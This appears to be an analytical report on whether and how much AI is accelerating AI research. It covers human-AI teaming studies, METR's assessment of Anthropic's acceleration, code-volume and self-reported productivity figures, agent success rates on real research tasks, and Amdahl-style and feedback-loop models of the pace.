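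Anthropic counts this task as open-ended because the engineer didn't know what the answer would look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a language model also sorted the tasks by difficulty.

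The rise is probably real, though changes in what people asked for could account for some of it. The 76% figure is harder to interpret. A judge that reads only the session will miss mistakes that are discovered later, and may overlook the same kinds of mistakes Claude does. Every session also began with a person who had chosen the task and thought Claude might manage it. The 76% therefore applies to Claude working under human direction, and doesn't show that Claude could do three-quarters of open-ended research alone.

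### When does a team beat its better member?

Experiments mostly show that a person and an AI working together do no better than the better of the two alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores.

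When the person was better than the AI, human-AI teams outperformed either alone (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams had losses on decisions and gains on creating content, and that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents repeat the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever partner, human or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means that the average team beat about 70% of people working alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI by itself.

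Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a person who gets 70% of questions right works with an AI and has the final say. The person notices half of the AI's wrong answers and corrects them, but also wrongly overrules one in ten of its right answers. Out of 100 questions:

| AI's right answers alone | Mistakes the person corrects | Right answers the person spoils | Team's right answers |
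|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6 | 74 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 89.6 |

With the weakest AI, the team beats both partners. With the other two, it beats the person easily but does worse than the AI. The person's checking is equally good in all three cases, but it does more harm than good once the AI gets more than about 83% right. To help an AI that is right 99% of the time, a person who catches half its mistakes would have to overrule fewer than one in 200 of its right answers. The 2026 analysis also found that people gained most from working with an AI that was better than they were, which fits this example.

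A person can avoid this problem by not having the final say on everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, and they recommend testing it in controlled experiments. But it suggests that researchers should concentrate on the parts they do better, such as choosing problems, instead of second-guessing every line of an agent's code.

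People also seem to work better with AI when they learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Human–AI teams tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when the AI explained its advice and people later found out whether their decisions were right. With explanations but no feedback, teams tended to do worse than the better partner alone, perhaps because a good explanation makes wrong advice more convincing. A researcher gets plenty of feedback when speeding up code, but little when choosing a research direction that will take a year to produce results.

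*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a human "ceremonially 'in the loop'". It recommends that a research team establish in advance whether the person or the AI has proved better at each task, and which of them has information the other lacks. The team should also decide when the two should judge separately before they talk, and when to settle a disagreement by running an experiment. Judging separately is especially useful because a person who has already seen the AI's answer may simply agree with it.

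People and AI already work well together on some research tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI assessed the quality of systematic reviews, which summarize all the research on a question. Together they were 89–96% accurate, better than either alone.

Most of the evidence is about very different work, though. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) examined 53 experiments and found that most paired one person with one AI, often in games, object classification or military and aviation tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend trials that give the same AI research tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams. These would show directly whether people still improve the results, but they are expensive and require skilled researchers.

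An AI's partner doesn't have to be human, either. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks from studies of human teams, such as working out who caused a car crash from clues held by different members. Every model succeeded in every run on two of the six tasks. On a third, all 16 models that could solve the task alone also succeeded in every run. The people in the original studies did worse on all three. The studies were small and the tasks simple, but the results suggest that people have no special advantage at collaborating.

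### Trust, checking and lost practice

People who work with AI can be badly wrong about how much it helps. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the result as a snapshot of that time, and the tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% is out of date. The misjudgement is more worrying, because if developers couldn't tell whether AI was saving them time on code they knew well, researchers may not be able to tell which tasks to hand over.

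Checking also takes time, so delegating a task doesn't always save any. Suppose a person would need d hours for a task, and an AI succeeds with probability p. The person spends b hours explaining the task and c hours checking the result, and redoes the work if the AI has failed. Delegation then takes b + c + (1 − p)d hours of the person's time on average, which is less than d only if b + c is less than pd. At a 76% success rate, delegation saves time if explaining and checking take less than about six hours for an eight-hour task, or about eight minutes for a ten-minute task. One engineer in Anthropic's survey said that tasks of under ten minutes were rarely worth giving to Claude.

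The calculation assumes that the person catches every failure. If checking misses some, the calculation overstates the benefit of delegating, and the missed failures turn up later as bugs or false results. Anthropic's staff preferred to delegate work that was easy to verify, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. In AI research, checking a result properly may mean rerunning the whole experiment.

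AI can take over some of the checking, but people or other tools still need to catch what it misses. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

People may also become worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves. It took experience to see what was wrong with one of Claude's solutions, which a security engineer in Anthropic's survey described as "really smart in the dangerous way". Some staff worried that they were losing the skills to write and criticise code. By May 2026, one employee reported having written no code for about five months. Another said of days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

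Chan and colleagues also expect that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors. These are warnings and personal accounts, and nobody has shown that AI researchers have become less skilled. But if researchers do lose these skills, a company could keep asking them to approve its AI's work after they can no longer judge it. Their approval would still slow the work but would add little benefit.

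### Co-improvement

Some researchers think AI companies should aim to keep people involved. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, both then at Meta, argue against trying to build an AI that improves itself without people as soon as possible. They would build AI systems that are especially good at doing AI research with people, so that each side makes the other more capable. They call this co-improvement, and give three main reasons for it:

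- It should find important new ideas faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things.
- People could follow the research and steer it more easily.
- An AI working alone might pursue a badly specified goal, while people could keep the research focused on human needs.

People and AI would work together on almost the whole research process. They would choose problems, build benchmarks, invent methods, and design, run and analyse experiments. They would also develop safety methods and the values an AI should follow. In larger groups, the AI would gather people's views, organise the debate and look for agreement.

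Weston and Foerster argue that AI became good at coding because developers worked hard on coding, and that research collaboration needs the same effort, with its own benchmarks and training data. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* notes that benchmarks still rank AI agents on how they perform alone, so developers rarely optimise for things like whether users trust an AI's answers the right amount.

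Weston and Foerster's case that co-improvement would be faster than self-improvement is weaker. The experiments on teams suggest that working together on everything could be worse than dividing the work, at least where the AI is already better than people. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. As that happens, people will have less to add, and co-improvement will be faster only if people still know or notice something the AI doesn't.

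While mixed teams do the best research, a company has a selfish reason to keep its researchers. Once an AI does better alone, each human decision is a delay, and a company that removes people may overtake one that keeps them. This is a serious objection, and Weston and Foerster don't explain what would stop companies from removing people. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers, and that cost or negligence could lead them to give up oversight they could still provide. Anthropic makes a similar point about pausing AI development, which it thinks would achieve much less if only one company did it, because another would take the lead.

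A company might keep some people anyway, because a few researchers' salaries are small compared with the huge amount of computing that a bad decision about a frontier training run can waste. This reason holds only while people make such mistakes less likely. The safety reasons for co-improvement could still apply after that, since people might want to steer AI research even if they slowed it down. Companies would probably need to agree to keep people involved or have governments require it, and Chan and colleagues list a minimum level of human involvement among the rules that policymakers may have to consider. Under such a rule, a company would need human researchers' permission even if its AI had all the skill and information it needed.

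## How much faster is AI research when humans and AI work together?

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Other figures from the same company are much larger. Its staff were merging eight times as much code per person as in earlier years, and those using its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. All three figures could be right, because there are four quantities that people often confuse:

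- Code written. This can rise without helping anyone if the extra code isn't worth much.
- Time saved on a task. Halving the time for a task makes little difference to someone who spends an hour a week on it.
- A person's output, meaning how much useful research someone finishes in a month. This can rise without models improving any faster, for instance if experiments have to wait for chips.
- The pace of model improvement. This matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with AI assistance, such as a bigger budget.

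The first is the easiest to count and the last is the hardest to explain, so most published figures measure code or report people's impressions of their own work.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after working with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of past improvements in training methods, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR doesn't accept payment for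 such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR measured the pace of improvement using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that each rise of about five points on Epoch's index has coincided with a doubling in the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. So if the score rises twice as fast, task lengths double twice as often, but this doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable.

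METR's overall judgement is less precise than its estimate for the index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, includes METR's reasons why the estimate could be wrong. It could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

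The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The company had reported a 1.7-times acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate otherwise didn't change.

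METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a large speedup. It had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on adding compute. Most of the METR staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, though they still disagreed among themselves.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material.

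METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, since outsiders can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves. Seeing the full report might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. The index result is the part outsiders can follow most easily, but it probably isn't METR's best evidence.

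Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat. This concern is reasonable if the details would be useful at other companies. It also means that companies may be least willing to publish the strongest evidence about how AI speeds up research. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with the more detailed figures that OpenAI has released.

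McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks". He said it would cover where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous abilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from the group's findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

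### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it now makes an extra year of progress each year. AI would account for 0.8 of that extra year, so without AI the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be making its research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). With the same 80% share, replacing the doubling with the low and high ends of METR's range gives about 1.2 and 2.1 times.

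In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga (2026) reported. The calculation above helps explain how this can be consistent with METR's doubling, which compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace rather than with its pace without AI. A company could double its old pace even if AI alone accounted for less than a doubling. But METR thought that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

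The 80% figure is harder to defend than the 1.9, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, since Anthropic kept adding compute but no faster than before. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace. Other causes, such as more staff or more compute for experiments, are still possible, and METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

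Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier.

The pace of progress has also changed for other reasons in the past. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved about two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. They came from a change in how companies trained and used models, at a time when AI agents could do far less research than they can now. If Anthropic made another improvement of that kind in 2025 or 2026, with or without AI's help, its effect would be hard to distinguish from a general speed-up in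 research.

Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, and OpenAI's researchers describe something similar. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said AI had helped carry them out. They said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

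People may take too much or too little credit for ideas that came up in a conversation with a model. But the answers suggest that AI was starting to contribute some of the ideas, at least in pretraining. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

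But the figure may still be evidence about output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The argument depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning and reading results, and that every project needs the two in fixed proportions. A reply to Kwa points out that even if coding became instant, they could only double their output and would have no use for more than twice as much code. Under the same assumption, they could use eight times as much code only if coding took up at least seven-eighths of their time before AI arrived.

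So Anthropic's staff are probably using code in ways they wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, a researcher who might once have thought hard about which of two designs was better might now build both. In a simple model where code can partly replace other work in this way, output grows by a factor of Cˢ, where C is the factor by which useful code increases and s is the share of their time researchers spend coding. The table shows the result for several assumptions about how much of the eightfold increase is useful.

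| Increase in useful code | Output if coding takes half the time | Output if coding takes a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in useful code, and the gain in output in the first case falls from 2.8 times to 2 times. If much of the code is for tools or experiments that hardly matter, the gain is smaller still. Another reply to Kwa describes using the extra code to test more product ideas at a lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before.

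The code count is therefore decent evidence that people's work has changed a lot, but we can't use it to tell a 1.3-fold gain in research from a 2.8-fold gain without better information about what the code is for. It is even weaker evidence of how quickly the models improve.

### Feeling 12 times as productive

People's estimates of how much AI helps them rose very quickly between 2025 and late 2026:

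| Who gave the estimate | Period | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| People in a METR survey | March 2025 | 1.3 times |
| People in a METR survey | March 2026 | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff, on an early Mythos model | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, on Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | About 6 times |
| Anthropic staff, on the best internal model | October 2026 | About 12 times |

METR (2026) asked a different question, about the value of people's work, and respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory a year later. They expected the gain to reach only 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the study, possibly because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's benefits before. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found signs that the highest estimates were too high.

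The last figure in the table comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR calls them very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for how it framed and worded its questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a useful test for claims about how much AI raises productivity. If AI makes everyone four times as productive, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping AI and having technical staff who work four times as fast without it at everything, including coding, thinking, writing and meetings. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put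 the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

People could honestly report a 12-fold gain while producing only about twice as much value. Suppose a researcher used to work 40 hours a week and spent 20 of them on jobs that agents can now do. The agents now do 460 hours' worth of those jobs each week, and the researcher still does 20 hours of other work. Doing all of this by hand would take 480 hours, 12 times the old working week.

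However, the researcher used to do only the most valuable 20 hours of those jobs. The other 440 hours are work that wasn't worth doing by hand, such as extra charts and experiments with little chance of success. If an hour of that work is worth a tenth as much as an hour of the old work, it adds the equivalent of 44 hours. The researcher's output is then worth 84 of the old hours instead of 40, or 2.1 times as much. The one-tenth is invented, but the example shows how a researcher can do in one week what would have taken 12 weeks by hand without achieving 12 times as much.

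A randomised trial doesn't rely on people's own estimates of how fast they are. In METR's 2025 trial, developers felt faster with AI but were slower. METR tried to run a newer version, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

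Timing the work had also become difficult, because a developer running several agents on different tasks at once can't easily say how long each task took. METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it couldn't give a reliable figure. A trial in which people do some tasks without AI is the most direct way to measure the time saved, but fewer people will agree to it as the tools get better.

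OpenAI instead surveyed 101 research staff about trade-offs. The median answer was that a team should give up 40% of its members to keep its coding agents for three months, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. In a separate question, the median answer was to give up 30% of the team's compute, which makes the agents about as valuable as 1.4 times as much compute.

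These answers are still opinions about a trade nobody had to make. Losing 40% of a team may also reduce its output by less than 40%, especially if the team's experiments are already competing for chips. But to answer the question, people had to compare AI with something they would miss, which is probably why the answers are so much lower than 12. The answers are also close to the 1.7 that follows from METR's estimates, but this could be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different companies and measure different things.

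### Agents on real research tasks

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its researchers use agents. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of computing a day at customer prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

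If an agent's working day were as valuable as a person's, each researcher would be producing nearly seven times as much as someone working alone. OpenAI's models have not improved anywhere near seven times as fast. On its internal version of Epoch's index, the best models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to iXBT, which is 17% more than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year from late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and OpenAI and Epoch may be tracking different models. Much of the growth in agent use also came too late to have had its full effect on finished models.

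OpenAI warns against treating its figures on code and experiments as a measure of the overall pace of progress. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. OpenAI also reports that several teams' office hours, where researchers used to bring broken experiments, had fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Staff say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. That probably saves a good deal of time, though nobody has measured how much.

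Naam thinks data of this kind is a serious problem for forecasts based on benchmarks. In his analysis, agents at Google reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. For agents at OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes, after he adjusted it upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The gap with the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, is more than a hundredfold.

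He also finds that progress on real tasks is slower. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Google's published figures cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of 80% as the required success rate. Suppose one request in ten is impossible because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. An agent then has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it has to succeed at all the others, however short the tasks are. Naam adjusts the OpenAI data to try to remove this effect, and reports that the adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions. The same agents look much better at lower levels of reliability. OpenAI estimates that they complete 46% of tasks lasting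 two to four hours.

Agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work, so a single task length for "AI research" leaves out most of the variation. OpenAI puts its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. For broader groups of tasks, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

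METR gives each new model much the same benchmark tasks, so its results are a good guide to whether models are improving. Those tasks are tidier than real work, whereas company records include the unclear instructions and faulty tools that researchers deal with. However, the tasks in company records change from month to month. Success rates could stay flat while agents improve if researchers give them harder work as they come to trust them. The rates could also rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn to avoid delegating jobs that agents do badly. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the increase it found.

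Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against using benchmark results to predict how long an agent can work unaided in an AI company. They are much weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because METR attributed the acceleration mainly to AI assisting researchers. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if the researcher notices the failures quickly. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July. Those tasks would count against the agents in a measure of unaided work, but they still contributed to the research.

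Naam accepts that exponential growth would close even a very large gap fairly soon. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, which would take around 18 months if task lengths on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as they have on METR's tests. His evidence from June to October suggests it will take longer, but four months is a short time to measure a trend, especially when researchers keep changing what they ask the agents to do.

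## Do the parts that still need humans limit the pace?

AI speeds up some parts of AI research much more than others. OpenAI's agents, for example, are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models. If people have to do the slow parts, the overall pace depends on how far progress on the fast parts can make up for them.

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. A bakery that runs out of one brand of flour can use another. Flour and ovens are complements, because a bakery with one small oven won't bake more bread by buying more flour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for inputs needed in fixed proportions and rises as the inputs become easier to swap. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 count as complements, and those above 1 count as substitutes.

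### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out the strictest version of this limit for computers in the 1960s, and the same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI can help with 90 of them. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, it takes nine hours and the other part still takes ten. The project now takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes its part 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the human part would still take ten hours, so the project can never be more than ten times as fast.

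If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the work as a whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI's part is 10 times faster | AI's part is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The 50% row of this table corresponds to the reply to Kwa about Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, which was that instant coding could at most double a researcher's output.

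A company can get closer to the limit by moving people to the slow part. In the 100-hour example, with an AI only ten times as fast, a researcher who waits for the AI finishes a project every 19 hours. A researcher who starts the next project while the agents work finishes one every ten hours. But each project still needs ten hours of somebody's time, so the same staff can't do more than ten times as much.

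To exceed this limit, the company has to hire more people or change its methods so that each project needs less human work. If it cut the human work per project from ten hours to five, the limit would double to 20 projects.

Anthropic argues that its progress would keep compounding even if Claude never became good at choosing research directions. It estimates that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work, and expects people to spend most of their time on it while Claude does the rest of the work. If the human share is 5%, the work could go at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous gain, but a company could make it only once. The gains would keep compounding only if the human share kept shrinking, so Claude would have to take over some of the direction-setting. The argument also assumes that people who used to write code can choose directions as well as those who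 were already doing it.

### Where the work piles up

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and human code review had become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week reviewing code would need 32 hours to review eight times as much with the same care.

Anthropic responded by having Claude review every change as well. Claude catches some bugs that people miss, but that doesn't show it could replace human reviewers.

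Backlogs have also formed at later stages of the work. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Its chief operating officer described working very hard to add capacity. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the bottleneck in computer security moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

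Scientists in other fields report something similar. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also treats how to check the large number of ideas AI is expected to generate as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

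A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow without research slowing down, since scientists could be testing as many as ever while thinking of more. Whether the extra ideas help depends on how well somebody can choose between them. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in ten is right. If it chooses at random, it will find about one correct hypothesis a year whether it has 20 to choose from or 200. But if somebody can rank the 200 well enough to put ten of the 20 correct ones in the top 20, testing ten from that group would find about five.

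*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing which ideas to test by how plausible they are, how much the test would cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Computing costs money too, so an AI system has to make the same kind of choice before any laboratory work, when it decides which idea to simulate next. Research taste therefore becomes more valuable when ideas are easy to generate, and models do badly on some tests of it.

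AI researchers have an advantage over most of the scientists in the survey because they can test many ideas entirely on a computer. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow, no matter what AI does.

### A softer ceiling

Amdahl's law assumes that AI can't reduce the amount of human work each project needs. In practice, extra AI labour can sometimes replace human judgement, as when researchers build two designs instead of choosing between them, and this raises the limit on the overall speedup.

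Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Most economic models of AI research instead lump all research labour together, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research by no more than (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

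With σ at zero and 90% of tasks automated, this gives Amdahl's limit of ten. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 100. But a company needs a huge amount of AI labour to get near the higher limit:

| AI labour, compared with the human staff | Research output if σ = 0 | Research output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 10 times | 11 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 55 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 10 times | 93 times |
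| Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the main estimate, which raises the limit to about 370. The 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation. Its range is zero to 0.83, so it is unclear whether the true limit is closer to ten or to several hundred.

Each further improvement in AI also tends to take more research than the last. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and do its own tasks more efficiently. If it only becomes more efficient, the human tasks come to account for most of the cost of research, which economists call the Baumol effect. The company has to spread the same chips across more work if AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient.

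Tadepalli estimates both speeds from recent trends and runs 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both speeds are fast enough in 49% of the simulations. Human-only tasks are the sole obstacle in 7%, and the cost of AI labour in 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

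The 7% is probably too low. To estimate how fast the human tasks disappear, Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. In the main estimate, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But a task's length is a poor guide to whether it still needs people. Judging a proposal in the TASTE experiment apparently took people only minutes, but most models couldn't do it reliably, even though they could complete programming tasks that take people many hours. AIs might still be unable to do tasks like that after years of growth in their time horizons.

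### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more general question, which is whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They describe a loop with three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

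return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, or close to one:

- The return to research is how much algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level.
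- The effect of capability on research is how much the research effort grows when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their rough estimate is 9%, or 0.09.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is 6.5. This means that algorithms that are three times as efficient add about seven points to the index.

The product of the three is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59, which is too low to meet the condition. The middle factor would have to be about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

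At a strength of 0.59, each improvement leads to a smaller one. If researchers make algorithms 10% more efficient, the better models eventually help find a further improvement of nearly 6%, then one of about 3%, then about 2%. The total gain levels off at about 25%. At a strength above 1, each further improvement would be larger than the one before.

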